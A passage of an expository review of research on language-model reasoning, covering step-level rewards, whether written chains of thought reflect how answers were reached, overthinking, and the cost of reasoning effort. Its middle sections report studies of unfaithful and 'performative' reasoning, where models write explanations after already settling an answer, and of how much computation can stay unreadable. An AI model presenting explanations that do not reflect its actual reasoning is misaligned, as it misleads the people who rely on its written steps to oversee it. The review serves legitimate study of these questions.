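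The benefit grows when an error can carry through more steps. On the shallowest version of an arithmetic puzzle, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.4%, slightly below the 99.4% of a method that only reads forward. On the deepest version, it scored 56.5%, compared with 46.6% for the forward-only method.

Looking back for causes also produces more false alarms. On medical reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B still found the first error in only 40.0% of flawed solutions, up from 27.6% with the forward method, and it correctly accepted 71.1% of sound solutions, down from 81.8%. Used as a training reward, the method would catch more bad reasoning but also penalise more good reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't train a solver on the method's judgements.

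People face the same difficulty, and the instructions for human labellers partly address it. Uesato and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step as a major mistake if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it, even if nothing in the step was false. A labeller following this instruction would mark the search for whole-number roots as a major mistake, but only if they knew the problem well enough to see that the search would fail.

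### When step rewards are worth their cost

Step rewards are hard to justify when a program can check the final answer, the model sometimes gets it right, and nobody needs the working. Uesato et al. and Kim et al. both found nearly the same accuracy without step rewards. The computation used to label one ten-step solution with rollouts could instead generate 36 more solutions.

The case for rewarding intermediate steps is stronger when a model fails every attempt at many of its training problems, though VeriGate's small gains suggest that a learned judge helps only a little there. The case should also be stronger for very long solutions, because their early steps are hard to judge from final answers. This is largely untested, since most of these experiments used short grade-school or competition problems.

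Step rewards are most clearly worthwhile when someone will use the steps. A student who copies a false rule from a solution with the right answer is worse off. In such cases, step rewards can be worthwhile even if they don't improve accuracy, especially if a program can check the steps. Such checks are often unavailable outside mathematics, code and games. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that learned judges extend rewards to open-ended tasks, but the judges' scores only approximate what people want, and human evaluation gets more expensive as the reasoning gets longer.

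It is unclear how much of this applies to the strongest models, because VeriGate, VeriLogic and the experiments with claim and mixed rewards all trained solvers of 8 billion parameters or fewer. A frontier model makes fewer wrong steps and recovers from a larger share of them, so step rewards can improve its accuracy less. Its mistakes are also harder for any judge to find.

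## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

Rewarding intermediate steps can make them more accurate, but accurate steps don't necessarily show how a model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes validity from faithfulness. A chain of thought is valid if each step is correct and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. A third property, legibility, is how easily a reader can follow the text. The table shows three possible responses to the algebra problem whose correct answer is 28.

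| What the model does | Valid | Faithful | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 28 from its training data, then writes the standard derivation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misremembers the product of the roots as −4 and calculates 44 from it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes only "6, 4, 36 − 8" and uses each number | Yes | Yes | Barely |

The standard derivation would convince any reader, but the model would have answered 28 without it. The solution with the −4 is wrong, but it better shows how the model reached its answer, because the −4 caused the error.

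All three gaps in unaided reasoning make the written steps harder to rely on. A model that settles on an answer early may write its explanation afterwards. Without an outside check, a reader cannot tell from the text whether the model remembered a formula correctly or invented it. Training on final answers does not directly penalise invalid steps. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that such training favours relevant and mostly true text, because both qualities help a model reach the answer, but does not reward brevity or stating a conclusion early.

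To test faithfulness, researchers change or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. They may also insert an error and let the model continue, or cut the chain short and make the model answer at once. They can also train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the final answer before the model writes it. The probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

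### Editing the text or the activations

Editing a step is an imperfect test of whether the model used it, because the model reads the edited line and may follow the new text even if it made no use of the original. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with changes made inside the model. The models in the study followed chains of two to six made-up facts, each linking one invented name to another, and wrote down every name along the way.

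For the text edit, the researchers replaced one of these names and had the model continue. For the internal change, they kept the text but replaced the activations at that name with activations from a run in which the underlying fact was different. Each change implied a particular new final answer, and they counted only that answer as a success.

Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of internal changes, compared with 11.3% of internal changes at random positions. The model therefore used most of the steps it wrote, but text edits made its reliance on them look stronger than internal changes did. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 points with two lookups and 6.6 points with six. Some of this gap may come from the limits of the internal method, since the predicted answer followed only 83% of the time even when the researchers changed the fact itself inside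 the model.

### Text written after the answer is settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model settles on its answer. They cut chains of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. Unlike the token-level signs of early commitment, this method shows which answer the model has settled on. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

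Confidence usually jumped instead of rising gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the commitment boundary. Depending on the test, Gemma often reached it 13–23% of the way through a chain, and gpt-oss-20b 43–68% of the way through. Before the boundary, a model sometimes settled briefly on other answers. These were mostly the same across separate attempts at a problem, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

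The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems by up to 5 each. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Numbers altered | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That claim is too strong, since altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact first part when only the later numbers were wrong. Where the settled answer was already right, a recheck had no error to correct. The researchers caution that the later text may have uses they didn't measure, and that forcing an answer may make a model commit to one it would otherwise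 have kept working on.

Boppana and colleagues found that the pattern depends on the kind of question in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a chain, they compared a probe's prediction, the answer the model gave when forced to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's classification of whether the text so far had indicated a final answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad test made up largely of recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before Gemini could identify the answer. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

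Boppana and colleagues call the mismatch performative reasoning, in which a model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that it already holds with confidence. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the four options three times, though the probe had put over 90% probability on the eventual answer from the beginning. On a question about Python code, by contrast, the model first favoured the Python 2 answer, then noted that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time as the text.

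Written doubt is some evidence of real uncertainty, but not proof. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU-Redux chains, compared with 2.0% in chains where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. The timing of these remarks had no consistent relation to changes in the probe's prediction.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven tests. At each step, they converted the model's activations into a probability for the correct answer and checked whether the text had mentioned that answer yet. Counting a probability above 0.3 as commitment to the answer, they found that the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal barely moved, which the researchers interpret as text written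 after the model had settled. Replacing the text of the clearest such steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing neighbouring steps did.

The 61.9% is a rough figure because a text match counts the answer as reached even if the model mentions it only as one possibility, and because agreement ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% across combinations of model and test. There is clearer evidence that text written after the model had settled on an answer usually looked like ordinary reasoning to the three language models that judged only the text. They assigned 82% of the cases they inspected to a different category.

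Reasoning could still be useful when agreement was low. Writing a chain of thought tended to improve accuracy most on tests where agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42), although one planning test accounts for much of that pattern.

### Does the text matter more on harder tasks?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a correct solution, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. Silver and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to study recovery. In Jia and Mu's test, a wrong final answer suggests that the text influenced the model, while a right one suggests that the model could reach the answer without the damaged step. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

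| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Without inserted errors, Gemma's accuracy on the three tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the text had more influence where the model was weaker. The type of error doesn't explain this difference. When the researchers changed only numbers, 3.9% of Gemma's grade-school solutions went wrong, compared with 64.5% of its solutions to a harder set of arithmetic problems. Within the general-knowledge test, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

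The true increase is probably smaller than the one in the table. When people checked a random sample, they found that errors had spread in 0% of grade-school cases, 15% of general-knowledge cases and 24% of hard-reasoning cases. The test also doesn't separate a model's reliance on the text from its ability to repair it. A model near the limit of its ability may follow a false line because it can't recognise the error, even if it would have reached the answer without the original step.

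When a model recovers from a false step, it may write a correction, which shows the reader that the step was wrong. It may also silently ignore the step, leaving a line in the text that played no part in the answer. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably separate these cases. The share of recoveries that a language-model judge called silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions.

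Longer tasks don't always make a model rely more on its written steps, either. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup experiments, Qwen3-4B used them at about the same rate when the number of lookups rose from two to six. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% to 29.7%.

### Steps that look important

Even if the whole chain determines the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which steps determined it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance that the model would reach its original final answer. This is like a change in state value, except that the target is the model's own answer, correct or not. They sampled 50 continuations from each step of solutions by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with long reasoning turned off.

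In one geometry solution, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching the final answer didn't change. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, because this remark led it to find a wrong sign. Such steps were rare. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

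Language models were poor at picking these steps out from the text. On the main set of problems, the best judge without special training got only a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped mostly with solutions that had wrong answers. In those solutions, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were important, compared with 8–16% in solutions with right answers. The wrong solutions may have been easier partly because the decisive step was often the line that stated the answer.

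A step can be necessary for an argument and still score zero on this measure. If a strong model always writes p + q = 6, its chance of answering 28 is the same before and after that step. Du and colleagues infer that many problems are effectively solved before the response begins, because the share of solutions likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61% with long reasoning turned on. But each sampled continuation includes all the reasoning still to come, so a high chance of success at the start doesn't mean the later reasoning is unnecessary.

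Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, instead compare the logic of the text with what the model used. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it. They then estimate how much the model's predictions depend on those steps (D₂) and how much they depend on the rest of the earlier reasoning (D₁). The unfaithful share is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

If the line "36 − 8 = 28" depended heavily on an abandoned guess several lines earlier, D₁ would be large. Answers with a larger unfaithful share tended to be less certain, but the share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether they were correct, so a right answer is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it is faithful.

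### Can a weaker model continue the reasoning?

Another way to measure legibility is to test whether a weaker model can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave the beginnings of correct chains to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, and had them try to finish the problems. Each reasoning model's score was the small models' average accuracy across beginnings of every length.

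GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models at solving the problems (81%), but ranked 11th for how well the small models could continue its work. Kimi-K2-Thinking, with 70% accuracy, ranked first. More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure (correlation −0.39), but a fairly accurate model's work can also be easy to continue, as Kimi's was. Longer chains helped the small models, though the ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length. The ranking also held when they left out any beginning that already contained the answer.

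When Phi-3-Mini checked mathematics solutions, a larger share of its objections were justified for models with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.90). On graduate-level science, no such relation remained after adjusting for length, probably because a small model lacks the facts to check those solutions. Among correct solutions, three open reward models scored those with more of this kind of legibility almost no higher, so training on their scores would be unlikely to encourage it.

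Roytburg and colleagues couldn't include models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary is a different text from the one the model used, so readers can learn little from a clear one about how legible the original was.

### When the steps have to be written

Relying on written steps is most justified when a model can't do a task without them. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. If a task needs a longer computation than the limit, some of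 the work has to pass through the text.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves related limits for already trained models. If filler or a repeat of the question replaces the chain of thought, accuracy can't exceed a certain ceiling, and it falls to chance on tasks where every step depends on the previous one. Open reasoning models also fell back to the baseline on one such problem when they had to answer without a chain of thought.

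Some of the mathematical limits are too loose to settle practical cases. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a proof that a model with L layers can't carry out L dependent lookups in one pass if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is their size, p is the number of bits per value and n is the length of the input. For a model with only two layers, 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit values, n would have to be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, far longer than any possible text. That the same bottleneck causes failures at ordinary lengths is a hypothesis that needs experiments to support it.

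Even when a task requires written steps, the necessary results may be hard to follow and scattered among many lines that have no effect on the answer. How much a model can work out before writing also depends on its design. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has recurrent depth, which lets a model do more operations in sequence before it writes anything. A task that forces an ordinary model to write out its intermediate results might therefore not force Astra to do so.

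## How much computation do these failures waste?

Wrong attempts cost money too, so the price of a correct answer depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a perfect check tells the user which attempts are right. The user then needs 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost of a correct answer = (cost of generating an answer + cost of checking it) / p.

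If an attempt costs $0.10 and checking it costs $0.02, a correct answer costs $0.48 on average when 25% of attempts succeed and $12 when 1% do. If none succeed, no amount of spending will produce a correct answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar measure, cost-of-pass, which Erol and colleagues use to compare models with human experts.

Estimating cost from an average success rate can miss most of it. If a model solves half of its problems 25% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the estimate based on its average rate of 13% is $0.92 per solution, but the true average is $6.24.

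Attempts per problem need a limit because the model can't solve some problems at all. Suppose half the problems are unsolvable, and each attempt at the others has a 25% chance of success. If the model tries each problem until it succeeds or reaches ten attempts, it solves 94% of the solvable ones but uses about 73% of its attempts on the unsolvable half.

### The share of the bill that pays for reasoning

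*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared 27 model configurations on seven tests, using May 2026 prices. In runs with reasoning turned on, the chain of thought accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost, and the prompt and visible answer made up the rest.

That share isn't all waste, since the chain of thought may make the answer right. It also describes only single answers, not long tasks, in which an agent rereads its growing history at every step. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, software repair tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort cost $0.27 on average, including $0.17 for input.

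### Thinking about unknown facts

Models most clearly waste computation when they think about a fact they never learned. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with questions in Arabic and English. Each model answered every question eight times. The researchers called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right and unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown.

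Two of the three models tested with reasoning used about twice as many reasoning tokens on unknown facts as on known ones. On the Arabic questions, Gemma 4 12B averaged 1,062 tokens for unknown facts and 561 for known ones, while gpt-oss-120b averaged 412 and 210. Qwen3.6 35B used about the same number for both.

In all three models, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts preceded a wrong answer. Much of this follows from how unknown facts are defined. With eight usable answers, at least seven must be wrong, so a figure near 88% would be unsurprising even if the models thought equally long before right and wrong answers. The comparison of lengths is more informative because the definition doesn't depend on how long a model thinks.

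Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort barely helped on a sample of about 150,000 facts. Its average reasoning grew from 73 to 1,420 tokens, but the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose only from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, high effort did slightly worse than medium. Nearly half of the high-effort attempts hit the length limit before the model finished reasoning, and the researchers excluded facts with too few usable answers, so the gain in Arabic may be overstated.

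A system could avoid this waste by first estimating whether the model knows the fact. Aijaz and colleagues simulated such a gate for Gemma 4 12B on the Arabic questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 0 |
| Think first | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% | 1,006 |
| Answer only if the gate allows it | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% | 0 |
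| Ideal retrieval when the gate blocks an answer | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% | 0 |

The simulated gate samples one answer and uses the answer key to let the model proceed only if that answer is correct. A real gate would have to predict whether the answer is correct and would make more mistakes. It could use a probe, since the researchers could tell fairly well, from the model's activations before it wrote anything, which facts it knew and which it never got right. The researchers describe the last row as an upper bound, so real retrieval would probably do worse.

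These were mostly obscure facts. Thinking helps more with facts that a model has stored but can't easily recall. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that both sizes of the model did better on knowledge tests at higher effort.

### Wordy and harmful overthinking

Overthinking means continuing to reason after reaching the right answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call it verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it isn't. In the algebra problem, checking 28 three more times would be verbose overthinking, which wastes only the extra tokens. It would be harmful if the model decided during those checks that the product of the roots is −4 and changed its answer to 44, because the whole attempt would then be wasted.

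Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced two 32-billion-parameter models to reason for set budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, the software added the word "Wait". When the model reached its budget, the software inserted the marker that ends the thinking, which forced it to answer. The researchers counted how often a larger budget turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

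For DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 AIME problems, they report that losses overtook gains at about 7,000 tokens, with 60 right answers lost and 55 gained from there on. But accuracy kept rising, from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, before falling to 54.9% at 16,000. The counts also don't match their description. Each is supposed to cover every change from a starting budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as that budget rises, yet the reported losses grow from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000.

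The 7,000-token threshold is therefore unreliable, and the final drop in accuracy amounts to about half a problem. The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger. Doubling the budget from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised accuracy by 8.7 points, while doubling it from 8,000 to 16,000 raised it by 1.1 points. On another set of mathematics problems, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

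Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with chain length when the model was not forced to write long chains. This is only weak evidence that longer chains reduce accuracy, because harder problems tend to produce longer chains.

Caldarella and colleagues had models answer from each partial chain of thought, without changing how long the models reasoned. On AIME 2025, Qwen3's final answers were right 58.3% of the time, but in 91.7% of cases at least one partial chain led to the right answer. They classify the difference, a third of all cases, as harmful overthinking.

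No system could reach 91.7% in practice, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right. The figure also includes lucky guesses. Someone guessing at random among four options would hit the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. AIME answers are much harder to guess, but a model that switches between several candidates can still produce the right one without sound reasoning. When researchers counted only answers that models had written out themselves, over 90% of later reflections left the answer unchanged.

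Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily stop it from reaching the right answer and then losing it. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops a model once its answer has stayed the same for two steps. In models that reason about images, the rule cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of questions on which a model found the right answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

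### What early stopping saves

Early stopping mainly cuts the text that a model writes after settling on an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. After they filtered out brief fluctuations, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

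The 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model's answer changed about 1% of the time when it had to choose a software tool and about 76% of the time on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Even on three harder tests, including AIME 2026, roughly 32–67% of the text came after the last change.

To decide when to stop, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its current answer would be its final one. Stopping early this way saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On the numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by roughly 4%.

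Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error costs. At $10 per million tokens, saving 500 tokens on each of 100 queries saves $0.50. If accuracy falls by two percentage points, the user also gets two more wrong answers. The saving is then worthwhile only if an undetected error costs less than $0.25, which may be true for a film recommendation but is unlikely for a tax return.

The probe also can't correct a model that has settled on a wrong answer, although it can reduce the computation wasted on it. Stopping attempts that will never reach an answer would save more. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...*, gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model up to 10,000 tokens for each of 200 AIME problems. The model failed to finish 43.5% of the problems, and only 11.5% of these unfinished attempts produced a correct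 answer. They used about 65% of all the tokens, because the finished attempts averaged about 4,100 each.

These failures were hard to predict early. A probe applied to the first 50 to 300 tokens scored between 0.56 and 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so stopping attempts based on its predictions would end many that would have succeeded. The model was also small and used greedy decoding, which makes repetition loops much more common than in ordinary use.

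Training can shorten the reasoning. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) used a model's token probabilities to identify its low-confidence text, then penalised that text when a response ran too long. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one version of the method cut the average response from 6,252 tokens to 2,313 and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3%. However, responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on AIME, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit. Some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing within the limit rather than from better reasoning.

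### What more effort buys

Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning to pay for. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's own report on the model, describes an effort scale from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the prompt stated an effort level b, and each response lost some reward for its length:

penalty = the smaller of C and k(b) × (reasoning tokens / reference length),

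k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ).

C is the largest possible penalty, and k₀ is the rate at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training. τ controls how quickly the rate falls as effort rises. If τ were 25, a response's penalty of 0.10 at effort 50 would fall to about 0.037 at effort 75 and about 0.014 at effort 100. Training compared responses only with others at the same effort level, so a long response at high effort was never judged against a short one at low effort.

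DeepSeek's paid service offers three effort settings: low (50), high (75) and max (100). *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model, reports that DeepSeek found efforts of 60 to 80 recover most of the maximum setting's accuracy with well under half the tokens. The guide recommends maximum effort only for hard tasks. More effort therefore still improves accuracy near the top of the scale, but each further gain takes many more tokens.

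Wani and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models, with a few declines:

| Model and test | Change in effort | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | Medium to extra high | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | High to extra high | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | High to extra high | +1.3 |
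| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | +2.4 |

The drop of 1.7 points is only about three questions out of 198, so it doesn't show that maximum effort is harmful. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, are based on far more data. Across the study, reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on earlier ones, such as competition mathematics, and least on tests of recall.

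Wani and colleagues treat a gain of five percentage points for five times the tokens as breaking even. The cost formula is much stricter, because raising accuracy from 50% to 55% with five times the tokens means using about 4.5 times as many tokens per correct answer, not counting the check. The extra computation is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences and nobody can catch them, but not when an easy check allows another attempt.

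Extra effort is often unnecessary on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues compared eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on tasks that each model solved at every effort setting. The highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. But turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna needed an average of 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

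On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight at extra-high effort that it had solved at high effort, and solved five that it had failed. Each task was run only once per setting, and in a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them.

### Which remedy suits which failure?

The cost formula can also compare remedies. At $0.12 per checked attempt and a 25% success rate, a correct answer costs $0.48 on average. A chain of thought four times as long costs $0.42 with its check, so it has to succeed 87.5% of the time to match that price. If the short attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the longer chain has to reach just 3.5%. Long chains are therefore easiest to justify on problems that short attempts almost never solve, provided the extra length helps.

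Retrieval can make a much larger difference when the model lacks information it needs. Suppose a $0.03 search supplies a fact that raises the success rate from 1% to 25%. The cost of a correct answer falls from $12 to $0.60. If the model already knew the fact and succeeded 25% of the time, the same search would raise the cost from $0.48 to $0.60. A model that uses outside help only when it is likely to matter avoids most of that added cost, as the FLyBy experiments showed.

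These estimates all depend on how accurate the check is. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the first accepted answer takes about nine attempts and costs $1.10, but it has only a 9% chance of being right. The table shows where spending more is most likely to help.

| Failure | What to pay for | What would waste money |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turns that differ between attempts | Several samples and a check | One chain that keeps revising its first idea |
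| The same wrong turn in most attempts | A different method or a useful hint | More samples from the same prompt |
| A missing fact | Retrieval or a question to a stronger model | More thinking |
| A long derivation that runs out of room | A longer chain or higher effort | Many attempts with the same limit |
| Correct answers that nobody can pick out | A stricter or different kind of check | More candidates |

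Copying an agent's files into several fresh agents did better than a single run with the same budget, so long research runs can need a mixture of continuing earlier work and starting fresh.

When the cause of a failure isn't known in advance, a system can try low reasoning effort first. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if an outside check rejected the result. If a low-effort attempt costs L and succeeds with probability s, and a high-effort attempt costs H, the average cost is L + (1 − s) × H, which is less than H when s is greater than L/H. For GPT-5.6 Sol, on the software repairs it solved at every setting, L was $0.27 and H was $1.24. If other tasks had the same ratio, the method would save money when low effort succeeded more than about 22% of the time.

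On the terminal tasks, starting at low effort instead of always using the highest raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its costs by 17.4%. All eight models solved more tasks this way, although four cost more. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt, which the high-effort runs didn't get. The method also used the benchmark's own grader as its check, and most users don't have a check that reliable.

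A user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and found that waiting made up over 80% of the total cost when GPT-5.6 Terra worked on the terminal tasks. This estimate is probably too high, because people can do other things while a model runs. Still, counting waiting time favors parallel samples in a way that counting only tokens doesn't. Eight attempts running at once take about as long as the slowest one, while a single chain with eight times as many tokens takes about eight times as long.
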